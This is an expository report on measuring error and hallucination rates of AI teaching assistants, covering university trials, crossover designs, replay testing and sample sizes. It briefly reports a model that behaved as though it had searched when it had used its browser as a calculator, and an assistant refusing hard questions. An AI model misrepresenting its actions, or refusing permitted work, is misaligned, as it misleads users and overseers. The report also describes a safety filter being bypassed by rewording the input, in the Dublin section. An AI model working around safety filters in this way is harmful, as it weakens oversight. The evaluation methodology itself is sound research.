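With about 79 students per instructor and a guessed *ρ* of 0.2, this comes to 0.17, so chance could produce differences of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Enrolling more students per class would barely help. Comparing instructors within the same course removes some of this noise, but the full-sample estimate of 0.29 is significant only at the loose 10% level. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, omits that estimate and gives only the larger one.

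The participation figures have a similar weakness. How many quizzes and discussions a student completes depends heavily on how many the instructor sets, and the group with the assistant could, by chance, have included several instructors who set few.

A more basic problem is that few students used the assistant. In the critique *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), education professor Bartanen cites the paper's own figures. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and engineering courses.

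This makes it possible to test whether wrong answers could explain the lower grades. Suppose the assistant affected only the students who used it. To lower the average by 0.29 standard deviations, it would have had to lower those students' grades by

$$\frac{0.29}{0.15}\approx 1.9$$

standard deviations each, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. An assistant that gave a wrong answer every time could hardly do this to people who mostly consulted it once or a few times. So either the effect is largely chance or it reached students in some other way.

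The researchers point to the wider use of AI at the university and in society. An official assistant may have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Instructors may also have changed how they taught once they knew the assistant was available. Neither explanation depends on how often the assistant was wrong.

The trial can't show that the assistant's errors were harmless either. If they had lowered each user's grade by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average grade would have fallen by 0.015 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect in a trial with 30 instructors. Liu, Sweet and colleagues collected students' interactions with the assistant and sorted their requests by type, but the outcomes they list are grades, activity and survey responses, with no count of wrong answers.

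Bartanen also objects to the word "tutoring". Instructors could set the assistant to guide students towards the answer instead of answering directly, but only two had it in that mode at the end of the term. The trial therefore mostly tested offering students an optional, course-specific question-answering tool, which they ignored.

### Learning gains can't reveal an error rate

Other trials of course assistants found small gains or no difference. In Georgia Tech's experiment in its online AI course, students with access to Jill Watson got slightly better grades. Of those students, 66% got an A and 3% got a C, compared with 62% and 7% of those without access. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the comparison shows what Jill Watson added to it.

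Georgia Tech's account gives no group sizes. If there were 300 students in each group, the difference in A grades would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points and could easily be chance. The difference in C grades would have a margin of about 3.5 points, so it would just pass the usual test for statistical significance. But a result from one grade band picked from several is unreliable. The researchers also work under a startup, Beyond Question LLC, which gives them an interest in a good result.

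Students with access reported a stronger sense of "teaching presence", meaning they felt someone had designed and organised the course well. They also reported more social presence. Both are useful in an online course, but a friendly assistant could improve them while giving wrong dates. Georgia Tech doesn't report how many wrong answers these students received.

In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for a test from an economics textbook, with a reward for doing well. Some students also had a GPT-4 assistant that answered from the course materials. Access raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the assistant from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read alone first. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*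 found that a RAG tutor in an introductory marketing course made no significant difference to students' performance, interest or confidence.

It would be a mistake to rank these assistants' accuracy by their effects on grades. A simple model shows why. Let *u* be the share of students who use an assistant and *e* its error rate. Let *b* be what users would gain if every answer were right, *h* what they would lose if every answer were wrong, and *s* the effect of having the assistant around at all, for instance because students attend fewer discussions. The average change in grades is then roughly

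$$D=u\,\big[(1-e)\,b-e\,h\big]+s$$

A trial measures *D* and perhaps *u*, which leaves four unknowns in one equation. If everyone uses the assistant, *b* is 0.3 standard deviations, *h* is 0.5 and *s* is zero, an error rate of 10% gives a gain of 0.22. If *s* is −0.22 instead, the same assistant has no effect, and even one that never made a mistake would produce a gain of only 0.08. The Maryland result and the gain in the economics experiment could therefore come from the same error rate or from very different ones.

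### Three exams in Dublin

*An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes an assistant built with GPT-4o-mini for a master's course on visual effects and video streaming at Trinity College Dublin. In spring 2025, the course's 43 students asked it 1,889 questions over seven weeks. Students could use it during an exam, which would have been a good opportunity to check its answers.

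The students took three open-book quizzes: the first before the assistant existed, the second with access to it, and the third after access was removed. The average scores were 53.5%, 52.5% and 52.3%. O'Regan and Kokaram compared each student's scores across the quizzes, found no significant differences, and concluded that a well-designed exam stays valid even when students can use an assistant.

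The scores don't show whether the assistant helped, because the three exams were different. The second emphasised higher-order thinking so that students couldn't get the answers directly from a chatbot. If the assistant raised scores by ten points on an exam ten points harder, the averages would look the same as these. Every student got access at the same time, so no group took the second exam without the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that this prevents strong conclusions about cause and effect.

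Students sent the assistant 564 questions during that exam, or 30% of everything they asked in the seven weeks. (The paper gives 38%, which is the share for the whole day.) An expert could have used the exam's marking scheme to judge many of the replies quickly. At the five minutes per reply that EPFL's instructor needed, checking a random sample of 200 would have taken about 17 hours and shown how often an assistant is wrong when a wrong answer can lose students marks.

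O'Regan and Kokaram tested the system only informally before the launch, expecting that it would be enough for the lecturer to check a few key questions. They call this a limitation and plan a formal accuracy evaluation. Students used the assistant anonymously, so the researchers couldn't compare the scores of heavy and light users or trace a wrong exam answer back to a wrong reply.

The 36 students who completed the survey rated the helpfulness of the answers 4.19 out of 5 on average. Four of them mentioned problems with answer quality, from vagueness to incorrect information.

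The team found two causes of failure. Short follow-up questions such as "what is the main reason" retrieved poor passages, the problem that Jill Watson's rewriting step is meant to solve. Before the launch, a safety filter also blocked the question "How do I install Nuke" as violent, although Nuke is the visual effects program that students use in the course. The team fixed this by replacing the phrase before it reached the filter. A stronger language model wouldn't have prevented that refusal, because the filter ran before the model.

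The assistant had an advantage over ChatGPT on recent and private information. It gave the current commands for a video-processing program, using the course materials, while ChatGPT gave outdated ones. In informal tests, ChatGPT was often just as good on public knowledge. Neither observation came from a graded comparison.

### A carefully prepared tutor at Harvard

The best-known crossover trial of an AI tutor took place in an introductory physics course at Harvard in fall 2023. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared a tutor called PS2 Pal with a class in which students worked through problems in groups under an instructor. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the study covered 194 students and that the AI version was more effective than the class. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* summarises the published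 trial as finding that students learned more in less time with the tutor and felt more engaged and motivated.

This is a strong result, because group problem-solving in class is harder to beat than a lecture. But the tutor's task was easier than a course assistant's. Kestin and Miller's team wrote instructions for each lesson in advance, based on their experience of teaching it, so the tutor didn't have to handle any question a student might ask about the whole course. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that students also used the tutor in scheduled sessions supervised over Zoom. At Maryland, where sessions weren't scheduled, most students never opened the assistant.

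The crossover design makes the comparison of learning much fairer, but the trial reported only learning, time, engagement and motivation, not how often the AI's answers were wrong.

Kestin has also tried the tutor as a homework assistant, and told KQED that it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. If the tutor makes more mistakes on hard problems, an error rate measured in the prepared lessons would understate the rate on homework. But a tutor can fail to help without saying anything false, so this impression doesn't show how often it was wrong.

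### Five errors in 3,617 messages

One trial did count errors, although it took place in secondary schools and the chatbot wasn't a course assistant. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools practised maths on a platform run by the company Eedi. Students who answered a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. For students assigned to chats, the platform chose at random each time between a human tutor and LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted for teaching. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi describe the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

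One of 17 human tutors read each message LearnLM drafted for a student and approved, edited or replaced it before anything was sent. The tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the other 926 and flagged five as factually wrong, which is 0.14% of all drafts (published as 0.1%).

The published list of errors shows how little some of them have to do with mathematics:

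| What LearnLM's draft did | How the tutor changed it | Type of error, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the student's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 | Changed it to 3 | Mathematical error |
| Inserted the Chinese word for "triangle" | Deleted it | Language error |
| Asked the student about "three numbers" | Changed it to "two numbers" | Hallucination |
| Told the student they had chosen "Certain" | Changed it to "Impossible" | Hallucination |
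| Misstated the probability the student had chosen as 0.3 | Changed it to 0.5 and rewrote the rest | Hallucination |

Judging by the tutors' corrections, at least three of the five drafts misreported the student's answer. None explained a mathematical idea incorrectly. Misreporting an answer is still an error, because a student who has just chosen "Impossible" will be confused to hear that they chose "Certain". Someone checking only for false statements about mathematics might have missed most of the errors.

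The 0.1% is a minimum, since the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had changed, which leaves out any mistakes in drafts they approved unchanged. They may well have missed some, because most of them said the best thing about LearnLM was being able to help several students at once, which leaves less time to check each message. If they were as bad at noticing errors as the statistics learners, who reported only 15% of their chatbot's mistakes, there would have been about 33 errors, or 0.9% of drafts. Qualified teachers with the correct answer in front of them probably did much better, so the true rate of such errors is likely to be below 1%.

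The definition of an error matters more. The team classified 33.6% of the edits, about 311 messages or 8.6% of all drafts, as improving "factual or contextual clarity". Many of those drafts weren't wrong. In one example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant for a graph, and the tutor replaced this with a simpler question about how many students were in the class. But a draft that misses the point of the problem could also fall into this category, and a course expert would count some of those as wrong. The error rate calculated from these logs could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to almost 9%, depending on what a grader counts as an error.

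LearnLM's task also kept the number low. Its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer, all from Eedi's library. LearnLM didn't have to search for anything, so most of the failures that affect course assistants couldn't occur. It was also instructed to write short messages that lead the student to the answer one question at a time. A question such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?" contains almost nothing that could be false, much like the hints in the homework mode at Mines.

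Students solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM and 60.7% of the time after one with a human tutor. The difference of 5.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it could be zero. A teacher had checked LearnLM's messages, so the learning results don't show how its uncorrected errors would have affected students.

The team randomly assigned each chat to LearnLM or a human tutor, so it could compare the two with the same students, as in a crossover trial. Several of the human tutors said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from the drafts they read. If they used these in their own chats, this contamination would make the measured gap too small.

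The comparison doesn't cover errors, because the team reviewed LearnLM's drafts but not the messages that human tutors wrote themselves. Human tutors also make typing mistakes and misread what a student has chosen. Without a count of those mistakes, nobody can tell whether LearnLM's rate of five errors in 3,617 messages is higher or lower than a human tutor's.

### Which trials counted wrong answers

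Counting errors in the LearnLM trial took little extra work because tutors already had to read every draft. In the other trials, replies went straight to students, so someone would have had to grade them separately.

| Trial | Model | What the researchers report | Were wrong answers among the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caccavale and colleagues | FLAN-T5 base | Ratings, preferences, stress, grades | No, but students described answers that missed the question |
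| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | GPT-4o | Grades, homework scores, website activity, survey answers, types of request | No |
| Georgia Tech | ChatGPT | Grades, teaching presence, social presence | No, accuracy came from separate prepared questions |
| O'Regan and Kokaram | GPT-4o-mini | Exam scores, number of questions, survey answers | No, but four students mentioned poor or incorrect answers |
| Harvard | Large language model | Learning, time, engagement, motivation | No |
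| LearnLM and Eedi | LearnLM, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Success on later problems, tutors' edits, factual errors, interviews, survey answers | Yes, 5 in 3,617 drafts, counted only among the 926 that tutors changed |

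## What a crossover trial needs in order to measure a hallucination rate

Grading the answers in a crossover trial like those in Denmark and at Harvard would give an error rate for each side. But the rates could differ even if both sides answered equally well, because students learn during the trial and choose their own questions.

### Two periods in random order

The simplest crossover trial compares two things, A and B, over two periods. Half of the participants, chosen at random, use A and then B, and the other half use B and then A. In a course, A and B could be two assistants, or an assistant and a human tutor. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists what a report of such a trial should contain, extending the checklist that many medical journals require for randomised trials.

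The main attraction of a crossover trial is that each participant serves as their own comparison. Bland's *Cross-over trials* describes a 1963 trial in which 12 people with angina spent four weeks on the drug pronethalol and four on a placebo. On the placebo, one patient had 2 attacks and another had 323. If we analyse the counts as though they came from two separate groups, the differences between patients obscure the drug's effect (p = 0.4). But 11 of the 12 patients had fewer attacks on the drug than on the placebo, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.006).

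Students also ask different kinds of questions. One asks when the homework is due, while another pastes in forty lines of broken code and will probably get more wrong answers from any assistant. In an ordinary trial, assistant A could look worse because it happened to get more students with broken code. A crossover trial reduces this problem because each student uses both assistants and asks them much the same kinds of questions.

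The periods themselves also differ. At Michigan, the assistants did much worse on the search engine than on the static website. If a whole class used A for the website and B for the search engine, B would look terrible. Statisticians call a change like this a period effect, and using both orders cancels it out. Let *τ* be the true difference in error rates (A minus B) and *π* the rise in error rates from the first period to the second. Let $c_A$ be the change in B's error rate caused by having used A first, and $c_B$ the change in A's error rate caused by having used B first. The difference between A and B in each group is then

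$$\text{A first: }\ \tau-\pi-c_A\qquad\qquad \text{B first: }\ \tau+\pi+c_B$$

and the average of the two groups is

$$\tau+\frac{c_B-c_A}{2}$$

Suppose A is wrong 4% of the time and B 8% on the first project, and both rates are 2 points higher on the second. Students who start with A get 4% wrong answers from A and 10% from B, a difference of −6 points. Students who start with B get 8% from B and 6% from A, a difference of −2 points. The average is −4 points, which is the true difference between A and B.

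The terms $c_A$ and $c_B$ represent carryover, and they cancel only if they are equal. Suppose A keeps asking students which assignment they mean, and they go on naming the assignment after they switch to B. This habit lowers B's error rate in the second period from 10% to 7%. The average difference then shrinks from −4 to −2.5 points, which understates A's advantage. *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024), a chapter of a standard handbook for reviewers of medical trials, notes that carryover usually makes a treatment's effect look smaller. It could also make the effect look larger. If B's mistakes discourage students from asking any chatbot hard questions, A gets easier questions in the second period and its measured advantage grows.

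### Why a break doesn't solve the problem of learning

Crossover drug trials often leave a gap between the periods, called a washout, so that the first drug can leave the body. But a student who has learned what a semantic network is won't forget it during a two-week gap. The textbook chapter *Cross-over designs* points out that most educational interventions are meant to have lasting effects, which makes crossover results hard to interpret.

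This objection is serious for a trial that measures test scores but weaker for one that measures wrong answers, because what a student has learned can affect an assistant's reply only through what the student types. A student who understands more may still ask clearer or harder questions. The chapter's alternative is to have one group start later than the other, but while the later group waits, it has no assistant answers to grade.

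Dwan and colleagues recommend against testing the data for carryover and keeping only the first period if the test is positive. The test compares participants' overall averages between the two orders, which brings back the variation between people that the design was supposed to remove. Bland shows how weak the test is with a trial of the drug nicardipine in 20 people with Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulation disorder. Patients who took the placebo first had on average 12 more attacks on it than on the drug, while those who took the drug first had only one more. Bland reads this as carryover, with the drug still working after patients had stopped taking it, but the test gives p = 0.5. A general fall of 5.5 attacks from the first fortnight to the second would produce the same two figures, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

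Senn's *The controversy over the AB/BA design* compares the test for carryover to a medical screening programme that nobody has evaluated, and concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. In a course, the nearest equivalent to a washout is to switch assistants when a new project starts and exclude answers from the first week after the switch. This would give habits formed with the first assistant time to fade, but students would still keep what they had learned.

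Researchers could also plan from the start to analyze only the data from the first period. Higgins and colleagues warn that this discards more than half of the information. It also gives up the comparison within each student, which was the reason for choosing a crossover design.

Even medical researchers often neglect these points. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments. Only 14 tried to address carryover in the analysis, and only 19 gave a margin of error that accounted for measuring each patient twice.

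### Different assistants get different questions

Students who use two assistants soon notice differences between them and ask them different questions, a problem that a drug trial can avoid by giving each patient two pills that look identical. Even a new label can change what students ask. Students at Georgia Tech asked far more questions within Jill Watson's range after the staff renamed it a "syllabus agent" and changed nothing else.

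Let $Q_A$ be the questions that students ask A and $Q_B$ the questions they ask B. Write $e_A(Q_A)$ for A's error rate on the questions it was asked, and $e_B(Q_A)$ for the error rate that B would have had on those same questions. The difference that a trial observes then has two parts:

$$e_A(Q_A)-e_B(Q_B)=\underbrace{\big[e_A(Q_A)-e_B(Q_A)\big]}_{\text{assistant effect}}+\underbrace{\big[e_B(Q_A)-e_B(Q_B)\big]}_{\text{question effect}}$$

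The assistant effect compares the two assistants on the same questions. The question effect compares two sets of questions put to the same assistant. In the following invented example, they cancel out:

| | Questions students asked A | Questions students asked B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if A answers | 6% | 3% |
| Error rate if B answers | 10% | 6% |

Students get wrong answers 6% of the time from both assistant A and assistant B, so a trial that only counted errors would find no difference between them. But A makes fewer mistakes than B on both the questions students ask A and the questions they ask B. The overall rates are equal because students trust A with harder questions. B's error rate on A's questions is 10%, so the assistant effect is 6 − 10 = −4 points. B's error rate on its own questions is 6%, so the question effect is 10 − 6 = +4 points.

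An instructor who wants to know how often students will be misled should look at the two 6% figures, while a developer choosing a model should look at the assistant effect.

An experiment with image generators suggests that the question effect can be large. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by describing it to a model. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote the person's descriptions. People using the ordinary DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. They also wrote descriptions 24% longer, though nobody had told them which model they were using.

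To separate the causes, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' descriptions through DALL-E 3. This gave an improvement of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. They attributed nearly all of the rest to people writing better descriptions for the better model.

That even split depends on which descriptions the researchers replay. When they ran the DALL-E 3 users' descriptions through DALL-E 2, the improvement over DALL-E 2 users' own descriptions was only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. By this calculation, the model accounts for 0.0144 of the total improvement of 0.0164, or 88%. Both calculations are right. They differ because the longer descriptions helped mainly when the model could use them, so the benefit comes from the combination of description and model. The assistant effect in the invented course also depends on which questions are used, at −4 points on A's questions and −3 on B's, so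 it's best to publish all four error rates.

### What replaying logged questions can do

A developer can measure the assistant effect without a trial by giving B the questions students asked A and having experts grade both sets of replies. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a replay of about 1,000 turns from a conversational assistant in everyday use. An old and a new system both answered, but users saw only the old system's replies. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 0.0%, but this rate covers only references to actions that the assistant can take, and another program blocks invented ones before they reach the user.

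OpenAI replays real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

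They also measured something close to the question effect by having GPT-5.4 reply to messages that people had written to GPT-5.2 and to messages that people had written to GPT-5.4 itself. If the choice of messages had been the only source of error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That is tolerable for misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies, but for a course assistant with a 5% error rate it would mean a forecast of 2% or 12.5%. The two sets of messages also came from different months, so the factor includes whatever else had changed in the meantime. A randomised trial avoids this by running both assistants at once and assigning users to them at random.

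Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large forecasting errors to another cause, differences between the replay software and the real product. One of the largest errors concerned GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 such replies per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. In a course, the instructor has to restore the documents that A could search at the time, or B will answer from ones that A never had.

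### Why replay breaks down for follow-up questions

Suppose a student asks A how to prove a formula, and A suggests induction. The student then asks, "Why does the base case start at 1?" If B had suggested a different kind of proof, the student would have had no base case to ask about.

The tester can leave A's reply in the conversation, but then B continues from an answer it didn't give, and any mistake in that answer counts against B as well. The tester can put in B's own reply instead, but then the student's next message may make no sense. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) measured how often this happens in 100 conversations from QuAC, a collection in which one person questions another about a passage of text. When a model's own answers replaced the original ones, 23% of the questions became invalid. Some contained a pronoun that no longer referred to anything. Others mentioned something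 that hadn't come up, or now had a different right answer. The tester can fix a missing reference by rewriting "it" as "Assignment 2", but that doesn't help when the student asks about a proof that B never proposed.

Replay also can't show what students would have written to a different assistant. A student who gave up on A after a useless reply might have asked B five more questions. The student who told Jill Watson what RPM stood for would have had no reason to do so with an assistant that interpreted the abbreviation correctly.

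Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation for this reason, although simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. Follow-ups may therefore matter less than expected, at least for rare misbehaviour in general chat. They probably matter more in tutoring, where each question tends to build on the last reply. Replay is safest for a conversation's first question, and the error rate for later questions has to be measured while students are using the assistant.

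### 213 prescriptions

A hospital study in Shanghai did count hallucinations, and its figures show how to analyse a paired comparison. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, check 213 prescriptions for problems such as a wrong dose. The model checked each prescription twice, once relying on what it had learned in training and once with the relevant parts of each drug's official leaflet supplied by the software. A hallucination was any statement that contradicted the leaflet or established clinical guidance.

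Without the leaflets, the model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%). With them, it did so on 10 (4.7%). The paired results are more informative than these totals:

| | Hallucination with leaflets | No hallucination with leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination without leaflets | 9 | 33 |
| No hallucination without leaflets | 1 | 170 |

On 179 prescriptions, the result was the same either way, so these can't show which method is better. The evidence comes from the other 34. If the leaflets made no difference, each of the 34 would be as likely to go one way as the other, and we would expect a split of about 17 to 17. The actual split was 33 to 1. McNemar's test, which the Michigan study could have used to compare its chatbots, turns this into a single number. With *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement,

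$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|33-1|-1)^2}{33+1}=\frac{961}{34}\approx 28.26$$

This is the figure Liu and colleagues report. The 1 subtracted in the numerator is Yates's correction, which makes the test slightly more conservative. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Flipping 34 fair coins would produce a split at least this lopsided about four times in a billion. An unpaired test with the same correction would give only 21.1. Dwan and colleagues ask researchers to publish a table like the one above, because nobody can reconstruct it from the totals.

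The paper describes its design as a crossover, but only the prescriptions crossed over in the hallucination count. Both versions of the model received the same 213 prescriptions, and no user typed anything, so $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ were identical and the question effect was zero by design. The comparison therefore measures an assistant effect, as a replay would.

In a separate crossover, two pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with and without the model's help, two weeks apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that what the pharmacists learned from the model may have improved their later unaided work. Such carryover would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was.

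The model's task was easier than a course assistant's. The software found each leaflet by its drug code, and the collection covered every drug in the sample, so the search couldn't return the wrong passage. Grading was also easier, because a leaflet gives graders a written standard, which a course would have to create for itself. The two senior pharmacists who judged the hallucinations agreed with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 for the two versions, while the instructors in the German study reached 0.47 at best.

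The rates are probably too low, because the pharmacists judged only the problems that the model raised and didn't count false statements in its reasons for approving a prescription. The rates also depend on the total used. Hallucinations made up 42% of the 101 problems the model raised without the leaflets and 11% of the 94 it raised with them. A pharmacist who has just read one of these warnings would care more about these figures than about 19.7% and 4.7%.

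### How many answers and how many students

Suppose an instructor expects an error rate of about 5% and wants to measure it to within 2 percentage points. If the answers were independent, the number to grade would be

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{0.02^2}\approx 457$$

Repeated answers to the same student add less information than answers to different students. Higgins and colleagues give the usual adjustment for data that come in clusters, called the design effect. If each student contributes *m* answers and the correlation between answers to the same student is *ρ*, then

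$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho=1+19\times 0.05=1.95$$

for 20 answers per student and a correlation of 0.05. The instructor needs 457 × 1.95, or about 890 answers, from 45 students. At five minutes each, grading them once takes about 74 hours.

The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. Higgins and colleagues call values below 0.05 typical for clusters such as schools and medical practices, but add that smaller natural clusters tend to have higher correlations. One student's questions are a very small cluster, so the correlation may be higher than 0.05. The next table shows what happens if it is three times as high, and what the instructor gains by grading fewer answers from more students.

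| Answers per student | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 892 answers, 45 students | 1,760 answers, 88 students |
| 10 | 663 answers, 67 students | 1,074 answers, 108 students |
| 5 | 549 answers, 110 students | 732 answers, 147 students |

With 110 students instead of 45, the instructor saves almost 30 hours of grading and runs less risk if the guess about the correlation is wrong.

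These numbers are for one assistant's error rate. To compare two, the instructor has to grade answers from both, but the crossover design recovers some of the cost. Let *ρ′* be the correlation between an answer that a student gets from A and one that the same student gets from B. With *S* students, *m* answers from each assistant and error rates near *p*, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{Sm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho-m\rho'\big]$$

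If students whose questions make A hallucinate more often have the same effect on B, *ρ′* equals *ρ* and the bracket falls from 1.95 to 0.95. With 45 students and 20 answers from each assistant, the margin of error on the difference is then about 2.0 points. If *ρ′* is zero, the margin is 2.8 points, the same as in a trial where 90 students each use only one assistant.

With a margin of 2 points, the trial would miss a 2-point difference about half the time. Even in the favourable case, the instructor would need about 89 students and 3,560 graded answers, or nearly 300 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A single course is enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 15% one, but distinguishing 5% from 4% would require pooling results from several courses.

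Researchers may find it harder to collect enough questions than to recruit enough students. At Maryland's rate of use, a course would need 500 students to get 45 who opened the assistant more than once. In Dublin, 43 students asked about 44 questions each, partly because they could use the assistant in an exam. A trial on Dublin's scale is feasible if students have a good reason to use the assistant.

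### A protocol for one course

An instructor with two assistants to compare could run the trial over two consecutive projects in one term.

1. Before the term, the teaching team writes down what counts as a wrong answer and as a hallucination, and which document wins if two conflict. It also fixes the number of answers to grade and the method of analysis, which should include the period but no test for carryover.

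2. The team fixes the exact version of each model, along with its prompt and search settings, and changes nothing until the trial is over. If a provider withdraws a version halfway through, the team reports the date and analyses the answers before and after it separately. Course documents have to change during a term, so the team gives both assistants every update at the same time and keeps a dated copy.

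3. A computer randomly assigns half of the students to each order. Both assistants have the same neutral name and the same page design, so that labels don't influence the questions. Students who work in pairs or project groups get the same order, since they will read each other's screens. If only whole class sections can switch, the trial becomes a cluster crossover, for which McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025) provide a separate checklist in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*. It then needs many sections, because two would be little better than the two groups in Denmark.

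4. The software saves every question with the conversation before it, the retrieved passages, the reply, the date and a code for the student. It also records who stopped using each assistant and when. Students who give up on a bad assistant would otherwise make it look better.

5. The team leaves out the first week after the switch and then draws the same number of exchanges at random from each student for each assistant. Refusals stay in the sample. Leaving them out would reward an assistant that refuses every hard question.

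6. Two people who know the course grade every sampled answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. They see A's and B's answers in mixed order, without names and in the same plain formatting, next to the documents as they stood on the day. They mark each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal, and note whether a refusal was justified. For each wrong reply, they also note whether it contains a hallucination. If an automatic grader helps to choose the sample, the analysis has to allow for its mistakes.

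7. Each night, the software puts the day's opening questions to the other assistant as well, without showing students the replies. Experts grade a random few hundred of these in the same blind way. This fills in all four cells of the table of assistants and questions. McNemar's test suits the replayed questions, where both assistants answered the same thing. For the live answers, the pair is the student, so the analysis uses the difference between each student's two error rates.

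8. The graders work through the sample every week, and the team tells students about the errors it finds. Someone who received a wrong deadline needs to know before the deadline passes, and if other students may have received the same answer, the correction goes to the whole class. These messages could themselves cause carryover, because a student who has received three corrections about A will ask B more cautious questions. The team can limit this by using the same wording for both assistants and keeping the running error rates private until the trial ends. It shouldn't hold back a correction to protect the data.

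## How students and their questions differ from benchmark users and prompts

A trial of a teaching-assistant chatbot in one class measures its error rate on the questions that class asks. Another class may ask a different mix, and benchmark writers choose questions for quite different reasons than students do. To apply an error rate from one setting to another, an instructor has to know how the questions differ and whether those differences affect the error rate.

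### What students ask

Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that 73.8% of requests to the GPT-4o assistant at Maryland were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The first category is too broad to predict errors, because it covers everything from a due date to the full solution of a problem. The percentages also come mostly from the one or two science and engineering courses where students used the assistant most.

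Hispanic students were more likely than White students to use the assistant. Students with better high-school grades were generally less likely to use it than those in the bottom quarter, though some of these differences were not statistically significant. If struggling students ask more of the questions, a log may contain more vague or mistaken questions than it would if all students asked equally often. This is a guess, since a student with poor grades can still ask a clear question.

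Liu, Hoang and colleagues studied a GPT-4 assistant that students at the Colorado School of Mines used in spring 2024. They found that 54% of conversations took place in the assistant's homework mode, and that students in the introductory course accounted for 68% of those. Students used the assistant most between 6 pm and 1 am, and their use rose before exams. Those in the operating systems course mostly ignored it until an exam approached.

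The Mines team also sorted 200 questions from each course by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering, through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating, to creating. Beginners' questions were mostly about applying, analysing and evaluating, while questions about remembering, understanding and applying were more common in the advanced operating systems course. Beginners also more often pasted in code or a whole problem, sometimes without a question, and left the assistant to work out what was wrong. An introductory course is therefore not necessarily easy for an assistant.

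*The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) describes a public collection of students' conversations with a chatbot. It contains 16,851 messages from 203 students in an AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2024–25. The students could use a copy of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o-mini, however they liked for programming assignments. The chatbot had no course materials, so it wasn't a course assistant, but the messages show what students type when nothing restricts them.

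| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Question about a concept, programming language or software library | 30.9% |
| Request to write, convert or summarise code or text | 25.7% |
| Context, such as pasted code, an error message or the assignment text | 18.0% |
| Question about the assignment, code or output at hand | 17.4% |
| Request to check work | 3.8% |
| Request to edit work | 2.5% |
| Off-topic or other | 1.7% |

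These shares are approximate because GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, and its agreement with human annotators on a fresh sample was only moderate (a kappa of 0.58). The annotators agreed no more closely with one another, which suggests that many messages fit several categories.

McNichols and colleagues also looked for links between the kinds of messages students sent and their grades. Students who asked more mathematical questions on one assignment scored lower on it. The researchers suggest that the model may have explained the mathematics badly, but it may be that struggling students asked more of these questions. The link could also be due to chance, because the team estimated up to about 700 coefficients and found 20 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 35 expected by chance alone.

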